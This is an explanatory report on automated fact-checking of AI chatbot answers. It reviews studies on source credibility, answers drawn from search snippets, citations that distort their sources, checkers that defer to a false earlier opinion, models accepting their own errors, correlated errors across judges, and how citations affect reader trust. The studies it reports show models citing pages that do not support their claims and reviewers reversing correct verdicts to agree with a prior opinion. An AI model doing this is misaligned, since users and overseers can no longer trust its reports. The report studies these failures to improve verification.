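A checker could also look up each site in a credibility database and discard those with low ratings. In *WILDSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an American website, to assess what three models retrieved for questions from real chatbot users. They separated factual questions from analytical ones, which call for comparison, judgement or advice, and scored the accuracy of answers to the factual questions from 0 to 1.

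| | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly credible sources, factual questions | 77.0% | 63.2% | 67.1% |
| Highly credible sources, analytical questions | 75.8% | 70.1% | 71.7% |
| Different sites retrieved, factual questions | 802 | 4,950 | 5,844 |
| Accuracy without search | 0.890 | 0.867 | 0.878 |
| Accuracy with search | 0.896 | 0.916 | 0.852 |

Of the three models, GPT-5.4 retrieved the largest share of highly credible sources but gained almost nothing from search. Gemini retrieved the smallest share and was the only one with a statistically significant gain. A high share of well-rated sources therefore doesn't guarantee better answers. But three models are too few to show that credible sources are unimportant, and GPT-5.4 had less room to improve than Gemini.

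Ceron and colleagues produced the accuracy scores with Loki, an automatic checker that splits answers into claims and searches Google for evidence. If a falsehood is widespread online, both the model and Loki may find it, and Loki will then count the error as correct.

Ratings also apply to whole sites, so they can miss errors on individual pages. A rule that accepted only sites with a perfect NewsGuard score would have let through News.com.au's story about the Chinese plane, and a 20-year-old BBC article can be out of date despite the site's good rating. Coverage is uneven too, since Media Bias/Fact Check rates only Western sources and would be little help with claims in Mandarin.

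A stricter option is to search only an approved list of sources. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, tested models on questions about public services, and its director of research, Elena Simperl, recommended keeping answers focused on authoritative sources such as gov.uk. This suits questions the government decides, such as who qualifies for a benefit. It suits other questions less well, because a claim the list doesn't cover gets no verdict and an official source may have an interest in the matter. Schuster and colleagues make a similar point about the models' preference for government sources, noting that lobbyists can capture institutions and that individuals from marginalised groups are sometimes more credible. Where the state controls the media, a list of official outlets could lead a model to accept propaganda as evidence.

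### Tracing a claim to its origin

None of these filters can detect whether five good sites are repeating one report. To find out, the checker has to trace the claim back to its origin. It could look for the earliest page, follow links and credits such as "according to", and compare the wording. It would then group the pages by origin and count each group once. In the bridge example, all five pages would be in the newspaper's group, and the builder's records would be in a separate one.

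Deleting duplicates is a crude version of this. Schuster and colleagues say it would solve their artificial problem, in which the tables were identical, but that real collections of pages are harder to clean up. Deleting duplicates without regard to their sources may also be wrong, since two news organisations may use the same words for an event that each has confirmed. Paraphrased copies may share no wording with the original, and a website may not credit its source or may link to a page that has disappeared.

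Tracing a claim to its original source does not show that the claim is true. If a newspaper took the year a bridge opened from a press release by the bridge's owner, the press release is the primary source, and it may be wrong. The checker would then need evidence from someone who had another way of knowing when the bridge opened, and for an obscure bridge that evidence may not be online.

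## How a checker reads the evidence and reaches a verdict

An AI system can search for evidence, find a good source and still give the wrong verdict. In an example from *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model with web search, was asked in a prompt dated 8 August 2026 whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna ran one search, limited to PayPal's website, and received 18 results. It opened none of them, replied that the statement was accurate and cited an article on the site. Enrique Lores had taken over as chief executive on 1 March, so the article was out of date.

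Luna put Chriss's name in its query, which may have favoured older pages about him. It then answered from snippets, the short extracts a search engine shows with each result. Even a model that opens the right page may misread it, or read it correctly and record the wrong verdict.

### Answering from snippets

Walters and colleagues collected 225 facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, the latest known training cutoff among their models. The facts included footballers' clubs, company revenues, deaths and warnings on drug labels. A model that relied on its memory would tend to give the old version.

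In the main checking task, the model had to decide whether a statement was accurate, or reply that it could not verify it. One version of the statement gave the current fact and another gave the outdated one, so a model could not do well by rejecting everything.

The researchers first tested Luna with OpenAI's own web search. They then gave Luna and five downloadable models the same ten saved search results for each fact, which always included a page with the right answer. They tested one of the downloadable models both with and without reasoning.

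Search helped every model. Without it, they judged between 46% and 58% of the statements correctly, about as well as guessing. With the saved results, accuracy rose by 27 to 42 points. (These figures leave out replies that the model could not verify the statement.)

Yet with OpenAI's search, Luna answered 53.6% of prompts without opening a page. With the saved results and the researchers' own search tool, it did so for only 9.9%, so the rate depends on the tool as well as the model. The table shows what happened with the saved results across all models and question types.

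| What the model did | Outdated answers | Answers with a citation that contradicted them |
|---|---|---|
| Opened no page | 87 of 1,366 (6.4%) | 62 of 962 (6.4%) |
| Opened a page but did not cite it | 17 of 990 (1.7%) | 11 of 683 (1.6%) |
| Cited a page it had opened | 8 of 632 (1.3%) | 29 of 1,258 (2.3%) |

Part of the difference may reflect which models skipped the page rather than the effect of reading it. Qwen3 8B, the smallest model, opened the fewest pages and also had the lowest accuracy on direct questions. But Gemma 4 31B opened a page only about a third of the time and still answered 92.0% of direct questions correctly, close to the 92.4% for gpt-oss-120b, which almost always opened one.

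Snippets were most misleading about sport. The downloadable models gave the old club in 20.2% of answers based only on snippets, compared with 2.1% of answers that cited a page they had opened. The snippets included the new club for 72% of the sports facts and the old club for 70%, so a model often had to choose between them. Snippets for changes to drug labels rarely contained the new information.

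Snippets are still useful for deciding what to read. In *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026), removing them lowered a search agent's accuracy by 2.9 to 6.8 points on three document collections, even though the agent made more model calls.

Luna is the lightest of the three GPT-5.6 models, and a stronger one might read more. But Luna's error rate could be higher in ordinary conversation, because most prompts required a fixed answer format, which made Luna less likely to accept false statements in a separate test without search.

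### When the model has the right page

To test reading separately from searching, Walters and colleagues took 50 statements that gave an athlete's former club as the current one. They tested three models without evidence, with search results to choose from, and with the athlete's current Wikipedia page in the prompt. The table shows how often each model accepted the outdated statement. The totals vary because some replies were empty.

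| Evidence | Gemma 4 31B | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 of 50 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
| Search results | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |
| Page in the prompt | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |

Access to the page almost eliminated errors for two of the models and halved them for Qwen. But search can also do harm. In the first row, Qwen accepted only one outdated statement without evidence but 16 after searching, perhaps because the snippets mentioned the old club. Its low figure without evidence may only mean that it rejected whatever it did not recognise.

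Putting the right page at the top of the search results helps a model much less than putting the page's text in its prompt. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tried both with two search agents on about 25 hard questions in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*. When the right page came first, the agents opened a page that settled the question in fewer than half of the runs. When the prompt contained the decisive passage, accuracy was 51.0 points higher for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points higher for Nemotron than when it contained a passage that didn't settle the question. Nemotron gained less partly because it often failed to stop searching. In 19 of 51 runs, it had the decisive passage from the start but kept searching until it reached its limit and gave no answer.

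Walters and colleagues looked inside three models to find out why a model can still give the old answer when the right page is in its prompt. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the researchers estimated which answer each layer favoured. Their prompts listed an athlete's old club among some true facts and then supplied a page naming the new one.

When Qwen3 8B got the answer wrong, the new club typically ranked above the old one in some of the later layers, but the old club overtook it just before the end. The same happened in gpt-oss-20b. The page had therefore influenced both models, but too weakly to change their answers. In Gemma, the old club stayed ahead. The researchers only observed what went on inside the models and did not test what caused it.

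Repeating the full question in the prompt after each opened page helped a little. It corrected 41 of 157 failed checks in which the model had to find one outdated line among several true ones. The researchers reran only failures, so some of the 41 might have come out right on a second attempt without the change.

### Whether a citation supports the answer

A citation is faithful if the cited page supports the statement it is attached to. Walters and colleagues used a narrower test and counted a citation as unfaithful only if the page contradicted the answer. For direct questions that asked for sources, 27 of 33 citations for outdated answers failed this test, compared with 6 of 694 for current answers. So in most of the outdated cases, a reader who followed the link would have found the error. The link in the PayPal example would not have helped, because the cited article was also out of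 date.

Citations fail far more often when missing support also counts as a failure. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 questions from the Stack Exchange forums to ten models with web search and compared 761,495 citations with the pages they linked to. Of these citations, 30.6% distorted their source, with rates from 12.3% for Claude Haiku to 44.9% for the worst model. Most citations were either fully supported by the page or had no basis in it, and fewer were partial distortions, such as a missing qualification.

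Only about 13% of Claude Sonnet's citations distorted their source, but its answers averaged nearly 13 citations, and 63% of the answers had at least one distorted citation. Reasoning seemed to reduce distortion in Perplexity's models. The rate was 34.1% for the standard model and 18.0% for the reasoning model, which also gave half as many citations.

Some of these statements may still have been true or supported by a different page. Another model, GPT-4o mini, graded the citations, and its grades agreed well with people's on a sample. But the researchers could retrieve the pages for only 63% of the original citations, and forums were especially likely to block access.

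### Evidence found, verdict wrong

You can't tell from a wrong verdict whether the search or the judgement failed. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) recorded what a checker found, what its model concluded and what the system finally reported. One of the 293 test claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity.

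| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| Search | Found a sentence stating that the holiday honours exactly those contributions |
| Reading | The model marked the sentence as refuting the claim |
| Reasoning | The model concluded that the claim was refuted |
| Verdict | The model entered "supported" |
| Automatic check | A program found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information" |

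The search worked, and the model read the sentence correctly. The automatic check correctly detected a contradiction, but it could only withdraw the verdict. If it had used the model's reading, it would have reached the right verdict. A user who saw this result would probably conclude that the search had failed and try another.

Pavlíček and colleagues first gave the checker small collections of evidence chosen by the annotators who had labelled the claims. The Wikipedia collections held about 50 passages each. For 100 real-world claims from the AVeriTeC set, the checker had the annotators' own questions and answers. A single search found all the necessary evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any.

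The checker still wrongly reported a lack of evidence for 34 claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted, even though it had the complete evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of those 33 cases, the model itself gave no verdict. In the other 18, it gave a verdict, but the automatic rules overturned it.

Some of the model's refusals were defensible. One claim described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a horror film, while the evidence described it as science fiction. The annotators counted the claim as refuted, but a film can be both. In other cases the evidence showed that a story came from a satirical website, and the model did not take this as proof that the story was false, though a human fact-checker would usually have been less cautious.

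Some verdicts were overturned because of plain design faults. One rule required an extra check whenever a claim reported what somebody had said. It identified these claims by verbs such as "declared", and it applied the check to "35% of revenue goes to states" because it misclassified "states" as a verb. This rule withdrew ten verdicts, seven of which had been right. On AVeriTeC, the rules together reduced the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65. They were meant to stop the checker from giving verdicts it could not tie to a passage, so removing them altogether would let such verdicts through.

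The main model, Qwen 3.5 9B, is small. The researchers also gave ten models, with up to 122 billion parameters, identical evidence for each claim. Each of the ten abstained on some claims that the annotators had decided, reporting too little evidence, and the 9B model did so least often. Eight of the ten sometimes gave a verdict that contradicted their own reading of the passages. The researchers did not confirm that the evidence in this comparison was complete, so some of the abstentions may have been justified.

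### When the evidence is harder to find

The same checker did much worse when it had to search full collections of nearly 21 million Wikipedia passages and 55 million passages from archived web pages. Its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 62.0% on FEVER (claims based on Wikipedia), from 74.2% to 57.0% on the harder FEVER 2.0, and from 65.0% to 36.0% on AVeriTeC. The table shows where it went wrong on the claims that had evidence.

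| Where the error arose | Small collections | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Some evidence was missing from the collection | 0 | 37 |
| The search missed some of the evidence | 0 | 28 |
| The system found the evidence but did not pass all of it to the model | 2 | 3 |
| The model had all the evidence, but the verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
| The check did not finish properly | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

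Nearly all the errors with the small collections came after the search, while most errors with the full collections involved missing evidence. The two columns are not perfectly comparable, because AVeriTeC's full collections held whole web pages, and the researchers could tell only whether the model had received some passage from each cited page, not whether it was the right one.

More elaborate searching did not recover the loss. One procedure prompted the model to judge whether it had enough evidence and searched again if not. Another generated a list of questions and searched for each. A third let the model choose its own searches, which took 8 to 11 model calls per claim, compared with about one for the simple method. In a repeat run, the follow-up search gained between one and four points, but the other two showed no clear gain. On 714 new Wikipedia claims, the model that chose its own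 searches scored 1.5 points lower than the single search, a difference that could be due to chance.

This is less encouraging than ElementCheck's gains from a second search. A larger model might also have planned its searches better than the 9B one. Small differences need careful interpretation because 32 of the 293 verdicts changed when the researchers reran the single search on the full collections, even though the model received identical requests for all but one claim.

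More text also made the checker too ready to reach a verdict. Annotators had marked 65 of the Wikipedia claims as having too little evidence to support or refute them. The checker agreed on 49 of these with the small collections but on only 14 with the full one. The small collections often held nothing on the subject, so abstaining was easy. The full one held related pages, and the model usually treated them as enough to decide the claim. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether any of these verdicts had good grounds.

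Other tests confirm that the balance between search errors and judgement errors depends on the task. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), replacing the retrieved documents with the right evidence raised language models' accuracy by 14 to 22 points. *Peerify* (2026), a test based on claims in peer reviews, attributes 36% of 150 sampled errors to missing passages. But giving the model the full text did not raise accuracy on the test's harder claims, because the hard part was combining and interpreting scattered evidence.

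### Claims with several conditions

Combining evidence is especially hard when one part of a claim is obviously true. Suppose a town council offers homeowners up to £5,000 to repair a roof. Further down its web page, the council limits the offer to the conservation area, and a separate note defines that area as only the streets around the harbour. A chatbot states that homeowners anywhere in the town can get up to £5,000 for a roof repair.

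The chatbot is right about who qualifies, the amount and the type of repair, all of which appear in the page's first sentence, but it is wrong about the location. A checker that checks the claim only against that sentence will pass it, and a homeowner outside the harbour area may order a new roof and then have to pay for it.

Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, wrote roughly 580 false claims of this kind. One was about a breast cancer trial open only to Japanese women with tumours larger than 2 cm. The claim gave the right disease and tumour size but said women of any ethnic background could join. The table compares how well eight models did on such claims and on ordinary false claims about clinical trials, where the error was in the most noticeable part.

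| Model | Detection rate, ordinary false claims | Detection rate, less noticeable errors | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.1% | 88.7% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 91.1% | 84.7% | 16.3% |
| o4-mini | 91.1% | 76.8% | 13.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.1% | 73.4% | 28.7% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.6% | 73.9% | 13.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6% | 82.3% | 15.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.6% | 86.2% | 24.3% |
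| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.1% | 84.7% | 23.8% |

Every model missed more of the less noticeable errors. The gap was wider on charts, where Gemini 3.0 Flash's detection rate fell from 87.3% to 60.6%. The two Claude models still detected errors fairly well, but they also rejected about a quarter of the true claims about trials, so part of their success came from being strict with all claims.

Liu and colleagues then told Gemini 3.0 Flash to break each claim into its conditions and accept the claim only if the evidence supported every condition. The model caught more false claims but also rejected more true ones. Looser instructions led it to accept more claims of both kinds. None of the prompts made it better at telling true claims from false ones.

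Listing the relevant facts separately did not consistently help either. The models improved when the researchers explained how the facts fitted together, which suggests they had trouble combining the evidence rather than finding it. The accuracy figures do not prove that a model checked only the most noticeable condition, since it might have considered all of them and misjudged one. GPT-5 mini generated the claims and a single researcher validated them, so some labels may be debatable.

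### Deferring to an earlier opinion

A checker can also gather the right evidence and then set it aside in favour of an earlier opinion. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested four models that used tools to judge whether other AI systems had completed their tasks. When the models also received a false opinion from an earlier review, they reversed up to 40% of the verdicts they had previously got right. The two Claude models usually investigated properly and reached the right conclusion before deferring to the false opinion. Warning a model about earlier opinions reduced the harm but did not remove it, and it also lost many of the corrections that earlier opinions had prompted.

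Most of these tasks involved software and files rather than factual claims, so the 40% figure may not apply to a search-based check. But a model that checks its own answer always starts with an earlier opinion, because it wrote the answer.

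## What happens when the checker is the model that made the error

A checker that never sees the original answer cannot be swayed by it. But a model checking its own answer may still repeat the error, because it has the same beliefs that led to it.

### Why two checks may be little better than one

Suppose a text contains 100 false claims, and two checks each miss 30 of them. If their misses are independent, the second check will miss 30% of the 30 claims that got past the first, so 9 will get past both. If it instead misses 80% of those 30 claims, 24 will get past both. The second check catches 70% of the false claims in either case, so its detection rate alone doesn't show how much it adds.

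Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that covers both cases and everything in between. If p₁ and p₂ are the two checks' false acceptance rates and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes on false claims, the share of false claims that pass both is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is what two independent checks would let through, and the second is what shared mistakes add. When both rates are 30%, the total is 9% plus ρ times 21%. A correlation of about 0.71 gives the 24% in the example. A correlation of 1 gives 30%, so the second check catches nothing the first one missed.

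A model that checks its own answer only once may catch fewer errors than it would in another model's answer, because it already made those errors when it wrote the answer.

### How often models accept their own wrong answers

The most detailed measurement of this own-error dependence comes from *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tested six small open models on five sets of questions about medical images. Each model answered a question about an image. In a new conversation, the same model then saw the image, the question and the answer, and judged whether the answer was correct.

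On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. The rate ranged from 46% for Phi-4-Multimodal to 92% for HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B. HuatuoGPT also accepted about 97% of its right answers, so its approval did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

A lenient checker accepts many wrong answers no matter who wrote them. To test whether checkers are also more likely to accept their own errors, Jin and colleagues had six models judge the same 20,394 wrong answers, which came from all six, without saying which model had written which. They adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each writer's errors were, and found that the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when it was the checker's own. A checker that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept about 70% of its own at the lowest ratio and about 90%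 at the highest.

The models might have favoured their own answers whether right or wrong. Jin and colleagues tested this on 1,200 answers, half of them right. On average, the preference for a model's own answers was 7.1 percentage points stronger when the answers were wrong (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0). But the gap was 26 points for Gemma-4 and close to zero or reversed for three of the other models. MedGemma, which had the highest odds ratio in the larger test, favoured its own right answers about as much as its wrong ones. A checker that solved the problem again and compared the results would do the same, because it would usually reach the same answer again, right or wrong.

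### Why solving the problem again did not help

Jin and colleagues also had the models solve the problems again without seeing their first answers. When the first answer was known to be wrong, the new one repeated the error or was compatible with it 79.0% of the time. In a separate analysis of 1,503 wrong answers, 8.3% of the new answers were right. Comparing the old and new answers missed 83% to 95% of the errors, depending on the question set. Simply asking the model whether its answer was correct missed fewer.

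Chain-of-Verification also hid the first draft from the model, and it did reduce errors. This may be because its checking questions were easier than the original task, whereas a second attempt at the same medical question is as hard as the first.

The repair that Jin and colleagues propose, MirageCheck, turns the answer into a small test that could refute it. Suppose a model says that a scan shows a mass in the left lung, and it approves that answer. The repair then works in four steps:

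1. The model answers the question again without seeing its first answer, and this time says the right lung.
2. It turns the disagreement into a neutral question, such as "On which side is the mass?"
3. A fresh copy of the model sees only the image and this question, and writes down what it observes.
4. The model matches the written observation to one of the two answers without knowing which came first. The approval stands only if the observation supports the original answer.

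The second answer doesn't count as a vote against the first. It only identifies what to look for in the image.

The best existing method in the comparison had the model describe the image before it saw the answer. MirageCheck reduced the average false acceptance rate from that method's 58.9% to 39.5% in the paper's main results, although the abstract gives a smaller reduction of 14.6 points. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, rose from 57.8% to 61.2%. MirageCheck was still weak, since guessing would score 50%.

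It also rejected more right answers. On one question set, PMC-VQA, the detection rate rose from 27.5% with ordinary self-checking to 59.7%, while the false alarm rate rose from 14.8% to 31.4%. The procedure needed about nine model calls per answer. A majority vote of nine ordinary checks worked less well, but the comparison was weak because the researchers used a setting that makes a model's repeated replies nearly identical.

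These results don't show how often a current chatbot would accept its own factual errors. The models were small and couldn't search the web, and the evidence was an image. Medical images also seem to be unusually hard to check. In a smaller comparison, five models accepted their own wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical images than on general ones. Own-error dependence may well affect checks of written claims too, but how much is unknown.

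### Whether models favour their own writing

A model could also accept its own errors because it favors its own writing style. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output above other models' output of the same quality. It differs from a blind spot, which is a gap or mistake in what the model knows or can work out. Rewriting an answer in a neutral style might remove self-preference, but a model that wrongly believes the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987 will accept that year however the answer is worded.

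Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found early evidence for self-preference in 2024. In their study, models judging summaries could recognise their own and tended to prefer them, and the preference was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own work. Other researchers soon proposed a simpler explanation, that models prefer text that is predictable to them, whoever wrote it.

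Later work questioned how much of the preference was bias. A strong model may rate its own answers highly because they are better. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) cites a 2025 study which found that, on tasks with checkable answers, most of strong judges' self-preference was justified because their answers were right. Uncertainty also contributes, because a judge that can't tell which of two answers is better will sometimes wrongly choose its own, just as it will sometimes wrongly choose the other. In 2026, Dani Roytburg and colleagues attributed almost 90% of measured self-preference to this uncertainty.

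Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the test. Ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose sets of 20 story elements from the same list of 200, then scored all the sets without knowing who had chosen them. Seven of the ten gave their own sets higher marks on average. The overall gap fell to 0.003 points on a seven-point scale after the researchers adjusted for set quality and judge severity and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks. With those two included, the gap was 0.18 points, but a further analysis that let the effect vary between judges found no significant self-preference.

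Chae and colleagues then told the judges that a set was either "your own selection" or the work of another language model, whether or not this was true. The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, while the real author made no detectable difference. In a follow-up test on research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score but lowered the score for feasibility, so it did not simply make the judges more generous. Neither test involved factual claims, but a system that asks a model to check "your answer" uses the same kind of label, and leaving it out has no drawback.

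Other 2026 work found little or no self-preference. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested four mid-range models on drafts that broke a simple instruction, such as to write in capitals. Each draft came with an edit that a program had confirmed would fix it. Models rejected 15.3% of valid edits to their own drafts, while other models rejected 20.4% of the same edits. The difference could be due to chance, and with only 85 drafts the test could have missed an effect of up to about 13 percentage points. The test also provides little evidence about own-error dependence, because the models were given the correction and did not have to find the error themselves.

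Żatuchin reanalysed 21,828 choices by five older models between human-written and model-written descriptions. The models chose their own text only 1.9 points more often than their general preferences would predict, a difference that could be chance. But they all strongly preferred model-written text in general. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges. (Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and says readers should bear this in mind.) If this preference also affects factual checks, using a different model as the checker would not remove it.

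An older test, *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), is closer to a search-based check. It had GPT and LLaMA models choose between false passages they had written and true ones written by people, and both strongly preferred the true ones. This suggests that a model can favor its own style and still choose the right source. However, the models may already have known many of the answers, so the result may not hold for a checker with a blind spot, which doesn't know the answer.

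### Errors that different models share

A different model should be less likely to repeat the original error when it checks the answer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared how well models checked their own solutions, solutions from their own family, and solutions from other families. Checking across families was often more useful, partly because models tended to favour solutions that resembled their own reasoning. Stronger models were more effective than weaker ones at checking other families' solutions, but less effective at checking their own.

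Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, perhaps because they learn from similar text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers more than 350 models and reports that two models often agreed when both were wrong. Errors were more strongly correlated between accurate models, so the problem may persist as models improve.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much correlated errors reduce the number of independent votes on a panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, the number of independent votes is roughly n / (1 + (n − 1)r). The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges provided about 2.2 independent votes. An unlimited number of judges with that correlation would provide about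 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas we would expect fewer than one such item if their errors were independent. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. Some of these errors may be debatable, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed.

Two other papers report similar losses. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, with an average error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes, and changing the model family, prompt style or random seed used in training did not eliminate the shared errors. Confidence does not reliably reveal shared errors either. *When LLMs Agree,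 Are They Right?* (2026) reports some wrong answers that GPT and Claude models both gave with high confidence, though its sample had only 46 questions.

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether two models judging the same claims share fewer errors when they come from different families. They used 15 open models and inferred each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one inference method, the average error correlation fell from 0.36 for models in the same family to 0.26 for models from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

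Their formula explains why the effect is so small. The table applies those two correlations to the earlier example, in which the first check misses 30% of false claims.

| Second check | Correlation with the first | False claims that pass both |
|---|---|---|
| Same family, misses 30% | 0.36 | 16.6% |
| Different family, misses 30% | 0.26 | 14.5% |
| Same family, misses 20% | 0.36 | 12.6% |

In this example, a more accurate checker from the same family is better than an equally accurate one from a different family. But neither model in these tests had written the claims, so the results don't measure whether a model is more likely to miss its own errors. This may be why switching families looked more useful in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, where models checked solutions that they or other models had written.

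Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, made a more direct comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, then planted 150 errors in them. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, with no statistically significant difference, so GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer rather than a different model. The records of Claude's reviews lack its original output, so nobody can fully check them.

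Song tried the same approach on Claude's analyses of claims in 12 articles that PolitiFact had checked. Over three reviews each, Claude found 55.8% of the 43 known errors and GPT-5.4 found 76.7%. Together they found 86.0%, but that took six reviews. Between 85% and 87% of what the reviewers flagged did not match a known error, although some of it may have been real errors missing from the list.

### What search adds and what stays shared

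Search can correct a blind spot because a page's content does not depend on the model's beliefs. But those beliefs can still affect whether the model searches. EAVer skips the search when it has high confidence in a claim, and a model confident enough to write a false claim may be confident enough not to look it up. Beliefs can also affect the query, as when GPT-5.6 Luna searched for PayPal's former chief executive by name. They can affect how the model reads the page too. Qwen3 8B sometimes still answered with an athlete's old club when the right page was in its prompt.

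A model can still find its own errors with the same tools it used to write the answer. *VeriHarness* (2026) gives several reasons. If several of the model's attempts disagree, the checker has something specific to investigate. It can also focus entirely on one doubtful claim and look up evidence that the first attempts left out.

A checker with access to outside sources can still miss errors if it solves the whole task again. *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (2026) describes a checker that used the same model as the agent it checked, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the researchers removed the step that split the check into targeted questions, the checker could still consult sources, but it tended to redo the whole task. About 87% of its flags were right, but it accepted many wrong answers because it could make the same reasoning errors as the agent. Repeating the whole task had also failed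 with medical images, where the models had no outside sources.

Jin and colleagues ran a small experiment that separates the effect of useful evidence from that of extra information. Five models checked whether a marked area was, for example, in the left or right half of an image. Their verdicts were correct in 48.3% of attempts without help, and in 57.3% when the researchers told them the area's horizontal position. When the researchers gave them its vertical position instead, which was true but irrelevant, 44.3% of verdicts were correct. A search that returns accurate pages about the wrong aspect of a claim may be similarly unhelpful.

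No published study appears to compare same-model and different-model checking when both checkers can search the web. Such a study would have to vary the search engine as well as the model, because two different models can make the same mistake if they read the same pages.

Suppose again that two checks each miss 30 of 100 false claims. For 10 of those claims, the search finds only pages that repeat the error, so both checks miss them. Each check also misses 20 of the other 90. Even if those misses are independent, about 4 of the 90 will get past both checks, which makes 14 instead of the 9 expected if all the misses were independent. Replacing one of the models would not help with the 10 claims. A different search engine might, unless the pages it finds repeat the same error.

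## How citations, colours and verification buttons affect the reader's trust

A checker's correct verdict doesn't help a user who overlooks, misunderstands or dismisses it. Many experiments on citations, coloured highlights and buttons test whether a design makes people trust an answer more. For oversight, more trust is useful only when the answer is true, so a good label lowers belief in false answers without lowering belief in true ones.

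Suppose readers believe 80% of a chatbot's true answers and 60% of its false ones. The table shows how three hypothetical labels might change these percentages.

| Label | True answers believed | False answers believed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Reassures readers about everything | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Makes readers doubt everything | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
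| Makes readers doubt mainly false answers | 80% | 30% | 50 points |

General doubt is harmful when most answers are true. If 90 of 100 answers are true and doubt makes readers reject an extra 20% of both true and false answers, they reject 18 more true answers and only 2 more false ones. An experiment can measure the gap between belief in true answers and belief in false ones only if it includes both kinds and records belief in each separately. Several of the best-known experiments don't meet these conditions.

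### Citations raise trust even when they are irrelevant

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and a program then searched Google for related pages to cite, much as Bard's double-check did. Participants saw zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the program replaced the relevant pages with pages it had found for other people's questions.

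Readers trusted answers with citations significantly more than answers without them, and one citation raised trust as much as five. Random citations also raised trust, but less than relevant ones. These citations linked to pages about other questions, so they gave readers no good reason to trust the answer more. The researchers did not grade the answers, so the experiment does not show whether citations led anyone to believe something false.

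Participants could see a citation's web address by holding the mouse over it. They did this for only 193 of 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%), and 114 of the 197 people who saw citations never did it. Trust was lower when they looked. When people had looked at random citations, they rated their trust in the answer at 7.55 on average, about the same as for answers with no citations (7.73).

Looking at the citations may have exposed the random ones, but participants chose when to look, and those who looked may already have had doubts. Ding and colleagues expected doubt to make people more likely to look. Seeing an address is also a limited check, because it can reveal that a page is on the wrong subject but not that a relevant page contradicts the answer.

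*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, run in spring 2024, with hypotheses and an analysis plan registered in advance. The researchers recruited 4,927 Americans, chosen to match the adult population by age, gender and ethnicity, though people over 65 were under-represented. Each participant read answers from Google's AI search to nine questions, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. The answers were worded the same for everyone, but the researchers randomly varied what appeared with them.

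Participants rated each answer's accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, which gave a trust score from 1 to 7. They also rated how willing they would be to share the answer with a friend. The table compares four additions with the plain AI answer.

| Addition to the answer | Change in trust | Change in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Links to sources | +0.091 | +0.121 |
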